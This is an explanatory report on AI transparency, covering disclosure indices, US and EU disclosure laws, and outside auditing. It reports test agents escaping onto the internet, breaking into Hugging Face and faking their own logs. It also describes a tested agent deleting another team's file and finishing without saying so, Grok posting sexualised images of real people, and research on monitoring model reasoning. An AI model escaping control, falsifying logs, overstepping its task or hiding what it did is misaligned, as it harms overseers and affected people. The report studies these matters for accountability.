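| December 2025 | 13 | 40.69 | IBM, 95 | xAI and Midjourney, 14 | Properties of training data (15%), usage data (25%), computing power (26%) |

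The percentages give the share of indicators on each subject that companies met on average.

The rise in 2024 came largely from the new procedure. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, found that developers released new information on 16.6 indicators on average, which added 14.2 points to an average score that would otherwise have been about 44. Some of this information added little transparency. For example, several companies earned points by stating that they had used no outside workers to create data.

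The transparency score of AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, rose from 25 to 75 in about six months for the same model, Jurassic-2. Most of the information it newly disclosed must have existed in 2023, when nobody had asked for it in this form. OpenAI's score for GPT-4, also assessed twice, rose by one point.

Companies disclosed more in 2025 about what their models can do than about how they made them or what could go wrong. Twelve of the 13 companies published results of capability tests, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at the time. Two supplied the code and prompts outsiders need to repeat the capability tests. None adequately disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data, so readers can't tell whether a model had already seen the answers. Companies also publish patchy information about how their models are used and how they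 affect society, and Partnership on AI warns in its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) that developers increasingly share such information only in private.

IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. It disclosed that its Granite 3 8B model had cost about $10 million, including $4 million for processing data. But Granite 3 8B is a small model, and IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may want assurances about training data before they build on a model. The next two companies, Writer and AI21 Labs, also sell to businesses. Wan and colleagues observe that the models thought to have used the most computing power came from the developers that disclosed the least about computing power. So IBM's case does not establish that OpenAI or Google could disclose as much without drawbacks.

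Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all released the weights of their flagship models but still scored poorly, at 26, 32 and 31.

### Whether companies really became less open

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reported a fall from 58 to about 41 in the third edition, but this may not reflect a decline in transparency because the team had changed most of the indicators. Nine of the 100 stayed the same, 55 were new, and 36 were altered, split or merged versions of old ones.

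Suppose a company meets 58 indicators. The researchers replace 20 of those with harder ones, and the company meets five of the replacements. Its score falls to 58 − 20 + 5 = 43, although it discloses the same information as before.

Many of the real changes to the rules made points harder to earn. Under the old rules, a company could earn a point for any clear description of its model's capabilities, even "text generation". The new rules require a list of the capabilities the developer specifically trained for. Other changes made points easier to earn. Companies now have to name only their five largest sources of each type of data, and they can often earn a point by explaining that a contract forbids disclosure. Nobody can say exactly how much the new indicators lowered the average, because the team did not also score the companies on the old ones.

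The companies also changed between editions. Based on the published scores, the average for the nine companies in both editions fell from about 55 to 49, a drop of six points, compared with 17 for the overall average. Most of the overall drop came from the five companies that left, which had averaged about 63, and the four that joined, which averaged about 22.

An average across nine companies can still be misleading. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while the other seven lost points. Four of them lost fewer than ten points each, which the harder indicators could easily explain. OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Mistral had prepared its own report in 2024 but did not in 2025, which probably lowered its score.

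Better evidence of decline comes from comparing what companies disclosed instead of how many points they got. Wan and colleagues give several examples:

- AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data in 2024 (1.2 trillion tokens), along with the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved. In 2025 it disclosed none of these for its new model.
- OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024 and named nobody in 2025.
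- Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4.
- Mistral's flagship model in 2024 had open weights, and its flagship in 2025 did not.

These withdrawals don't depend on the scoring, but they are selected examples, so they can't show how widespread the decline was.

The share of companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The team had approached a different and larger group, but some companies that had taken part before refused. Microsoft, for example, submitted a report in 2024 but declined in 2025. One company said its staff were too busy, and another said it did not see itself as an AI developer.

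Taken together, the evidence points to a real decline, but one much smaller than 17 points and uneven across companies.

### Counting disclosures

Even a perfectly consistent index might count the wrong things. EleutherAI, a research group that trains open models, criticized the first edition of the index in October 2023. Its main objection was that transparency is a means to other ends, such as accountability, and that the index added up disclosures mostly without regard to what harm each would help to prevent. Companies that aim for a high score can hire people to write a paragraph on every indicator without necessarily making anyone better informed. Large companies can afford this more easily than small research groups.

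The critics had a personal stake, since they had worked on BLOOM-Z, an open research model, or belonged to institutions involved in it, and they thought its score should have been 85 instead of 53. But several of their criticisms hold up anyway. BLOOM-Z lost points for not stating policies on users and their data that make sense only for a company running a chatbot. GPT-4 scored 48, including half the points on methods and basic facts about the model, although OpenAI had disclosed nothing substantial about how it built the model. Releasing the weights and the data, which would let outsiders check a developer's other statements, earned about three points out of 100.

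In correspondence that the critics quote, the index team replied that releasing weights helps a developer earn points on six indicators. This is a weak defence, because OpenAI earned five of those six for GPT-4 without releasing the model's weights.

Bommasani and colleagues expect a transparency index to make it easier for journalists, investors, customers and governments to put pressure on companies, and to strengthen employees who want their company to disclose more. They cite research that used internal documents and interviews to conclude that an earlier index, which ranked technology companies' policies on privacy and free expression, had influenced the companies. They also cite two audits of facial recognition. The first, in 2018, found that three companies' systems made far more errors for some groups than others. The second, a year later, found that those three had narrowed the gap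 considerably, while two companies that the first audit had not covered still had large gaps.

The facial recognition audits are good evidence that public comparison can change what companies do, but weaker evidence that a disclosure index is useful. The audits measured errors, so companies that improved their results misidentified fewer people. A company can raise its transparency score just by disclosing more, which may or may not help anyone.

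Wan and colleagues have since accepted part of the criticism, acknowledging that earlier editions gave points for disclosures that were not useful. This was one reason the team introduced harder indicators. The changes make scores difficult to compare over time, but they have probably made each point more meaningful. The team also publishes every company's answers, which are more useful than the totals for most purposes. For example, a journalist writing about energy can look up which companies disclose energy use and ignore the other 99 indicators.

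### Disclosures about written reasoning

Davies and Bearman avoid much of this problem because they start from a single purpose. Their study, published in November 2026 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, asks what developers would have to disclose for outsiders to know whether monitoring a model's written reasoning still works. They collected 21 possible disclosures and chose an indicator for each of five conditions that such monitoring depends on:

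- **Access and architecture:** whether qualified outsiders can read the raw reasoning and confirm relevant details of the model's design.
- **Naturalness:** how easily a person can follow the text.
- **Faithfulness:** whether the text reflects how the model actually reached its answer.
- **Detection:** what share of harmful behaviour gets past the monitor.
- **Uplift:** how much better a monitor does when it can read the reasoning as well as see the model's actions.

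Davies and Bearman then compared the latest system cards and published research from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They marked all three developers "partial" on the first four indicators and "full" on uplift. They conclude that no developer covers the whole set, but that at least one has reported something on each indicator, so asking for all five is realistic.

The scale seems too coarse, since it gives three companies identical marks. "Partial" can mean that a developer tested only one kind of task, published a summary instead of raw data, or put its results in a research paper instead of a system card. Google DeepMind, for example, got "partial" for both the readability and the faithfulness of its model's reasoning. It measures readability in the way that Davies and Bearman recommend, but its safety reports do not systematically cover faithfulness, which it has studied elsewhere.

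The choice of indicators also rested on the researchers' judgement, and two other researchers might well have chosen a slightly different set. They scored each of the 21 candidates from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including how informative it would be and how easily a developer could report it, but they defined only the two ends of the scale. One author assigned the scores and another reviewed them. About ten other researchers, some at leading AI companies, commented on the top candidates, but nobody scored the list independently to see whether the results would match. Two of the five conditions had a tie for first place, and the researchers broke each tie by choosing the more direct measure. Davies and Bearman acknowledge most of these weaknesses and describe close rankings as indicative.

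A more serious limitation is that the comparison relies on developers' own tests, which follow no common standard. Uplift was the only subject on which all three companies got "full" marks. They earned these by publishing the relevant results, but they used different tasks, conditions and measures, so readers can't tell from the results whose model is easier to monitor. Readers also depend most on the developers' word for uplift, which scored 2 out of 5 on the researchers' own scale for how easily an outsider could verify it, the lowest of the indicators they chose. Davies and Bearman recommend repeating the comparison with assessors who work inside the companies, or with an independent organisation that has similar access.

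## What the law requires companies to disclose

Developers that write system cards voluntarily can leave out whatever they like. Laws in California and the European Union now require some disclosures, and a New York law will do the same from January 2027.

| Law | Who has to disclose | What | To whom, and when | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Safety framework; report on each new model; risks from internal use; incidents | Framework and model reports to the public; internal risks to a state office, normally every three months; incidents to the same office within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
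| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Broadly the same large developers | Safety framework; incidents | Framework to the public; incidents to the state within 72 hours | $1 million, rising to $3 million for later violations |
| California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026 | Developers of generative AI that Californians can use, whatever their size | Summary of training data | The public, by the time of release | None of its own |
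| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models, since 2 August 2025 (fines since 2 August 2026) | Developers that supply such models in the EU; extra duties normally start above 10^25 operations | Summary of training data; technical documentation; for the largest models, risk assessments and serious incidents | Summary to the public; documentation to regulators on request and to companies building on the model; incidents to the EU's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

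### Safety frameworks and incident reports

SB 53 deals only with "catastrophic risk". The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The law does not cover a hiring model that discriminates, however many people it affects.

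A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces these risks, and must then follow it. With each new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. It can include this summary in a system card. The developer may redact trade secrets and details that matter for security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Frontier developers with less revenue need only publish basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses.

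Companies send the rest in confidence to California's Office of Emergency Services. Incident reports and companies' assessments of the models they use internally are exempt from public records law. From 2027 the office will produce a yearly report with anonymised totals, so the public will not learn which models were involved, as Khari Johnson (2025) noted on the news site CalMatters.

SB 53 also protects some employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel for such reports. But the protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and late amendments removed contractors, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower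 Protections* (Winshell, 2025) argues from these changes that the protections are illusory. That goes a little far, because California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a breach of SB 53. People outside the risk team who notice a danger that breaks no law have the weakest protection.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Later amendments made it similar to SB 53, but it gives companies much less time to report an incident. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to receive the reports. Illinois has passed a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

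The stricter duties in the EU's AI Act apply at a lower compute threshold than SB 53, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would fall under those duties but not under SB 53. Most large developers show that they comply by following a code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Companies that follow the safety chapter send the AI Office a framework and a report on each of their most capable models. They also report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and most of what they submit stays confidential.

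### Summaries of training data

AB 2013 covers generative AI systems released since the start of 2022. According to Shen and colleagues, the required disclosures include the size and sources of the training data, how developers collected and cleaned it, whether they bought or licensed any of it, whether they used synthetic data, and whether the data contains personal information or copyrighted material. The law requires a high-level summary and sets no penalty, so the state would have to sue under a more general law to enforce it.

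The EU's template for the summary requires developers to name the large public data sets they used and list the top 10% of web domains by amount of text taken (small companies may list fewer). AB 2013 requires nothing this specific. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the EU requirement.

### The case for "trust but verify"

After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter safety bill, in 2024, he asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach. According to a California State Senate release, SB 53 draws on the report's recommendations, though the report did not endorse any particular bill.

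*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that AI changes so quickly that a detailed rule written today may soon be useless, but that waiting for better evidence leaves people exposed. Companies also hold much of the expertise. The law therefore lets them design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence, and public bodies check their claims. The evidence then helps legislators decide whether stricter rules are necessary. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank usually wary of regulation, also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

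SB 53 relies far more on trusting companies than on verifying what they report. Companies write their own summaries for California's Office of Emergency Services, and nobody outside the company has to check them. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits, but SB 53 only requires a company to describe how it uses third parties.

The Carnegie report concedes part of this in its account of the law's first year. It finds that risks which were hypothetical when the law passed are now documented, including models that gained unauthorised access to outside databases. It recommends that California build its capacity to evaluate models, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. It still describes SB 53 as a critical first step. Its contributors are not detached observers. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped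 lead the 2025 report whose approach the new one defends, and he now works at Anthropic. Another writer has joined the emergency office, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Their suggestions for implementing the law are probably more useful than their overall judgement of it.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation doubts that California's SB 53 would work as a national law. Its *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that no agency can change the law's definitions, and that a state agency only recommends changes to the legislature each year. California passes hundreds of bills a year and can keep the law current, but Congress can take years to amend a law even when everyone agrees. A threshold of 10^26 operations could go out of date quickly if developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power.

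### Copyright and the gap between aim and information

Shen and colleagues call the gap between a law's aim and the disclosures it requires the "specification gap". Copyright shows how wide this gap can be. Suppose the novelist who wants to know whether a developer trained on her book also wants to know whether she has a legal case.

The general summary of sources that AB 2013 requires hardly helps a novelist find out whether a developer trained on her book. The EU's summary is somewhat more useful because it lists domains. If the list includes a site that hosts pirated copies of her novel, she has reason to suspect that the developer used one. She still can't be sure, because the developer may have taken only part of the site or filtered her book out. A site that contributed less text might also be missing from the list.

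To answer a yes-or-no query about whether one work is in the training data, the developer, or someone it trusts, has to search the data using a rule for what counts as a match. A twenty-word passage from a book might turn up in a dozen reviews, while a scanned copy full of misread letters might not match the original. A sensible tool would therefore search for many long passages and tolerate small differences. Even an accurate "yes" doesn't show where the copy came from, which can decide a lawsuit. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal judge ruled in 2025 that training on books the company had bought was fair use, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. The settlement produced a searchable list of the roughly 480,000 pirated books it covered, which gave authors something close to a yes-or-no query, though through litigation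 rather than a disclosure law.

With full access to the data, she or an expert could find every copy and excerpt of her novel, look for records of where each came from, and check whether the developer had removed copyright notices. But full access can't simply mean publishing the data, because that would distribute her novel, and all the others in it, to everyone. The sensible form of access is controlled inspection, for example by a court-appointed expert.

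Neither AB 2013 nor the EU summary goes beyond the first of these. Shen and colleagues think legislators can close the gap by requiring more disclosure, or researchers can do so by developing ways to verify an answer without revealing the rest of the data. For copyright, the yes-or-no query seems the best compromise, since it gives most authors the information they want while revealing very little to competitors.

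### Why the Hugging Face breach was not reportable

SB 53's rules on incidents also have a specification gap. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had no duty to report this to California, even though it is close to the kind of event that people had in mind when they called for incident reporting.

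The statute recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them without authority, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, results in actual harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and does so outside an evaluation designed to provoke that behaviour.

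*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) attributes the lack of a duty to report to this narrow wording. The agents injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so the breach did not qualify under any of the first three. OpenAI could lose control of hundreds of agents without having to report it, as long as nobody was injured.

Deception is the closest fit because, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, the agents faked parts of their own activity logs. Goyal and colleagues read the definition as covering only behaviour outside an evaluation, and the agents did this during one. That reading is open to some dispute, because the definition excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deception, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking. To count as an incident, the deception must also have materially raised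 the risk of a catastrophe. A deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services told legislators in August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". The office later said that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

Limiting which incidents companies must report is fair as a general principle, because an office that received a report of every minor break-in would struggle to pick out the serious ones. But if companies must report only after a death or injury, the state has little chance to learn from near misses, which is why aviation regulators collect reports of them. The Assembly's analysis shows that late amendments limited some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm.

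Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the breach. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". But the law's yearly review concerns only which models and developers it covers, so legislators will have to change the definition of an incident on their own initiative. OpenAI, which once opposed the law, has asked them to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

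OpenAI told European regulators about the breach. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that it was reportable under the AI Act but warn that future incidents may not be. One likely weak point is that the Act's duties apply to models a company supplies in the EU, while the most worrying failures may involve models that are never released.

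OpenAI published an account of the incident and let in outside investigators on limited terms, so California didn't need an official report to learn of it. But if a state learns of incidents only when companies choose to announce them, it is again relying on voluntary disclosure.

### Alleged breaches and the gap in enforcement

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times (Beatrice Nolan and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). In May, OpenAI had published the framework that the law requires. In it, OpenAI promised to assess every new model for four kinds of risk (cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and to place the model in one of three tiers for each. According to the complaint, OpenAI then released a preview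 of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, and said the newer document explains how its practices match legal requirements. This doesn't explain why the tiers are missing. The Midas Project adds that the older policy contains no assessment of loss of control, a prominent concern after the Hugging Face breach. Astra's system card does cover alignment and monitoring, but OpenAI did not tell readers how serious it judged the risk to be, and that judgement is what would trigger the safeguards it had promised.

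The Midas Project could find the omission without special access by comparing the framework with the system cards, which is a benefit of compulsory publication. But comparing documents can show only that an assessment is missing. If OpenAI had published a tier for each risk, outsiders could not have told whether the tiers were correct.

Under SB 53, only the Attorney General can sue for penalties. Three violations would cost at most $3 million, or 0.6% of yearly revenue for the smallest company that counts as large under the law. Under the AI Act, a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million. Companies also have a reason to promise less under SB 53, because they write the rules they must follow. A framework that committed OpenAI only to "consider" each risk would have been much harder to violate.

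California's main legal action so far is a November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI over the breach. The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance instead of SB 53. The Attorney General's office alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict control and constant oversight during testing, but ignored or missed signs that its agents had got out. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Derek Johnson, 2026) reports that the suit also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations. No court has yet tested these allegations. In August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

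Elon Musk's company xAI challenged AB 2013 in court on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets* reports xAI's two constitutional claims, that the law destroys trade secrets and that it compels speech in breach of the First Amendment. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI as saying that training data sets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, finding that xAI had described its secrets too vaguely to show that the law would expose them.

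xAI objects that AB 2013 requires too much disclosure, while Shen and colleagues object that it requires too little. They disagree about how much detail a "high-level summary" needs. The statute doesn't make clear whether a company can just write "text from the public internet" or must name every supplier. The first reveals no secrets but gives the reader no useful information, while the second might lose the company a commercial advantage.

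Shen and colleagues' "enforcement gap" concerns the accuracy of what companies do publish. They compare disclosures about data with the nutrition labels that inspired them, whose accuracy also depends on someone having the money and authority to check. Data disclosures are harder to check than nutrition labels, because a laboratory can measure the salt in soup, but nobody can reliably reconstruct a data set from a finished model.

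Checking a data disclosure means testing both its precision, the share of listed sources that the developer used, and its recall, the share of used sources that it listed. If a developer trained a model on 100 sources and lists 60, of which it used 50, precision is 50/60, or 83%, and recall is 50/100, or 50%. An outsider with suitable access can test precision by checking whether the model predicts the listed text better than similar text it has never seen. Recall is much harder to test, because the outsider would first have to guess which sources are missing. Authors care most about recall, since a company with something to hide will leave it off the list. Some facts leave no trace in the model, such as whether people consented to the use of their data or what the company paid the workers who labelled it. Regulators will learn of false statements about these mostly through complaints from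 workers and suppliers who know the truth.

### From disclosure to effect

The last gap that Shen and colleagues describe is that a true and complete disclosure can still change nothing. They cite research by Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, who found that most people neither understand nor use the large amount of information that disclosure laws produce. They also cite Monika Zalnieriute's warning that large technology companies can use transparency to give an illusion of change.

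The disclosures that AB 2013 requires may be of little use to ordinary users. A user who reads that a chatbot's training data include personal information has no obvious way to act on it. AB 2013 gives her no right to have her data removed, and a competitor's summary will probably include the same statement. The disclosures could be more useful to a publisher negotiating a licence or a lawyer looking for a company to sue.

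SB 53 has a better chance of affecting conduct because it turns a company's published promises into legal duties and doesn't depend on the public reading them. A single watchdog or regulator who reads the framework carefully may be enough to hold the company to them. It is too early to say whether companies behave more safely as a result. The alleged breaches by OpenAI, if confirmed, would show that companies don't always keep the commitments they publish.

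### Rules that the government keeps secret

The US government also withholds information. Under an executive order of June 2026, the White House drew up a voluntary framework for testing powerful AI models before release. It finished the framework in August but did not publish it, and only the participating companies have seen it, according to Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work*.

People who otherwise disagree about AI policy want the White House AI framework released. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that rules can restrain companies only if people outside those companies know them. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who is sceptical of regulation, called the secrecy "no way for our democracy to govern". Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen organisations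 from the left and right signed a letter in September asking for its publication. Democratic senators have demanded access, and the Foundation for American Innovation has filed freedom of information requests.

Transformer reports no official reason for the secrecy. The best available reason comes from Chilson, who accepts that the government may have good grounds to classify the tests. A published test of whether a model can attack a power grid might help an attacker, and developers could train their models to pass it. These risks justify withholding the test questions, but not the rules about which models the government tests, when it tests them, and what happens if one fails. The White House could publish those rules and keep the tests in a classified annex.

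Even leaked fragments have drawn useful criticism. The framework reportedly encourages companies to hand over a model only when it is close to release, and bars their employees from using it after the handover. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, noticed that this could push companies to run earlier and less safe versions internally. Officials might have fixed that before the rules took effect if they had let outsiders read a draft. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, expects secrecy to remain the default as long as the White House holds the power to regulate AI. Transformer concludes that Congress should pass a law to take over that power.

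## Testing AI systems from outside without special access

Anyone who can use an AI system can test it without waiting for the developer to publish anything. This requires only black-box access, the ability to send inputs and see outputs. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists outside researchers, civil society groups and ordinary users as the people who normally work this way. A developer's own staff can also inspect the model itself.

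### How a black-box test works

Take the model that ranks job applications. A tester who suspects that it treats two ethnic groups differently could proceed as follows:

1. Choose a property and define it precisely enough to count. Here it is the share of applicants whom the model recommends for interview.
2. Build matched inputs. The tester makes two copies of each CV, identical except that each has a name more common in one of the groups.
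3. Query the system. Each CV goes into a fresh session with the same settings, and the tester records the date and the version of the model.
4. Score the answers. "Recommend" or "reject" is easy to score. If the model writes a paragraph, someone has to decide whether it is favourable, and a second scorer should check a sample.
5. Estimate the difference between the groups, and how uncertain that estimate is.

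The last step determines how many queries the tester needs. Suppose the system answers favourably 60% of the time for one group and 55% for the other. With n separate queries per group, the 95% margin of error on the difference is 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40/n + 0.55 × 0.45/n). With 100 queries per group, the margin is about 14 points, so a five-point gap could easily be chance. With 1,000, the margin is about 4 points, which is smaller than the gap.

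If the true gap between groups is five percentage points, a test with 1,000 queries per group will miss it by chance nearly 40% of the time. The tester would need about 1,500 queries per group to detect it 80% of the time. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many queries.

Matched inputs make the test more sensitive, because the tester can compare the two copies of each CV. Suppose that out of 1,000 pairs, the model recommends only the first group's copy in 80 cases and only the second group's copy in 30. The gap is still five points, but the margin of error falls to about two, because the CVs that got the same answer both times no longer add noise.

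Outside testers who report only their significant results can mislead readers, as can developers who publish only their good ones. A tester who compares groups on 20 properties where they don't really differ should expect about one difference to look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold, and should therefore report all 20 comparisons.

### Gender Shades

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial systems that label a face in a photograph as male or female. The existing collections of test photographs consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore made their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist provided the final skin-type labels, which the researchers grouped into "lighter" and "darker". The systems had these error rates,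 in per cent:

| System | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Microsoft's system was right about 94% of the time overall, but it misclassified one in five darker-skinned women. A buyer who knew only the overall figure would not have guessed this.

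Poor photographs could have explained the gap, since the portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting. The researchers checked this by looking only at the South African portraits, which were consistent and included many lighter- and darker-skinned people. Microsoft's system made no errors on the men or lighter-skinned women in this group but misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women, so photo quality doesn't fully explain the gap.

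Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing*. All three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. The gap in error rates between the best and worst groups had shrunk from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named. Amazon's system misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%, while neither misclassified any lighter-skinned men.

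The Foundation Model Transparency Index cites this comparison in support of public pressure, but it is not a controlled experiment. Nobody had measured Amazon's or Kairos's system in 2017, so both may have improved as well. The researchers also chose these two companies for specific reasons, Amazon because it was promoting its system to police forces and Kairos because it had responded publicly to Gender Shades. Stronger evidence for an effect is that the named companies all released updates within about seven months of receiving the results, and that IBM and Microsoft referred to the study when they announced theirs.

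IBM also ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, whereas Raji and Buolamwini had measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers its system gave with more than 99% confidence. A customer who used every answer would have seen an error rate closer to 16.97%.

### COMPAS and the choice of measure

Outsiders who can't query a system can sometimes obtain its past outputs. COMPAS is a commercial tool that gives American courts a score for how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, used a public records request to get the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Its reporters checked which of those people faced new charges within two years. Among those who did not, the tool had rated 44.9% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants.

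Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a score meant much the same for Black and white defendants. Among defendants the tool rated as higher risk, about 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. Vadlamani and colleagues describe how an auditing tool confirmed both Northpointe's claim and its critics' claim, each under its own definition of fairness.

The two measures conflict because the groups had different rates of recorded reoffending. Imagine 1,000 people in each of two groups, of whom 500 in group A and 300 in group B will reoffend. A score flags 500 people in A and 300 in B, and 60% of those flagged in each group do reoffend, as Northpointe would want. But the score wrongly flags 40% of the people in A who would not reoffend (200 of 500), compared with 17% in B (120 of 700). Researchers later proved that a score can't be equally reliable for both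 groups and also make each kind of error at the same rate in both, unless it is perfect or the groups reoffend at the same rate.

The two sides cared about different people, so more data would not have settled the dispute. A judge wants to know what a score predicts, while a defendant who would have stayed out of trouble cares about her chance of being wrongly rated high risk, which could put her in jail. Her complaint seems stronger when the score helps decide who goes to jail, but that is a moral judgement the tester has to defend. Both measures also depend on police records, so if officers arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, that group's recorded "reoffending" rate will be higher.

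ProPublica published its data, so Northpointe and many academics could rerun the analysis and challenge it. Testers who keep their data private don't face that kind of scrutiny.

### Counting the images that Grok posted

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok posted the results from its public account on X, where outsiders could count them, and two groups did so separately.

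In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, New York Times reporters Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) estimated how many sexualised images of women Grok had posted on X. They got the total number of images from a company that collects posts on X. Grok had posted more than 4.4 million between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. The reporters analysed 525,000 of these images with two AI models, one to find images containing women and another to judge whether they were sexual, and people checked a selection of the results. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

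The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, randomly sampled 20,000 images that Grok made from 29 December to 8 January. Its table, reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, lists 12,995 sexualised images (65%), including 101 that probably showed children. Grok made roughly 4.6 million images in that period, so the estimated totals are about 3 million sexualised images and 23,000 of children.

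Sampling error hardly affects the first estimate, because the margin on the 65% is less than one percentage point. It matters more for the estimate for images of children, which is based on only 101 cases in the sample. Even if the Center classified every image correctly, the true figure could plausibly be between about 19,000 and 28,000.

The definition of "sexualised" matters more than either margin of error. The Center counted men, women and children, and included anyone in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, while the Times estimate covered only women. This may account for much of the difference between 41% and 65%. Neither total measures how many images were non-consensual, because an image alone doesn't show whether the person in it had consented, although many of the women plainly had not.

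These counts measured what people did with Grok, which testers can't learn from prompts they write themselves. But the counts covered only what Grok posted publicly. When X restricted the public account in January, Grok's separate app and website still let people make sexual images in private, and outsiders had no way to count those.

### Gray Swan's tracker

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to publish results from 17 sets of safety tests. One set measures how often AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) cheat on ordinary work. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without telling anyone.

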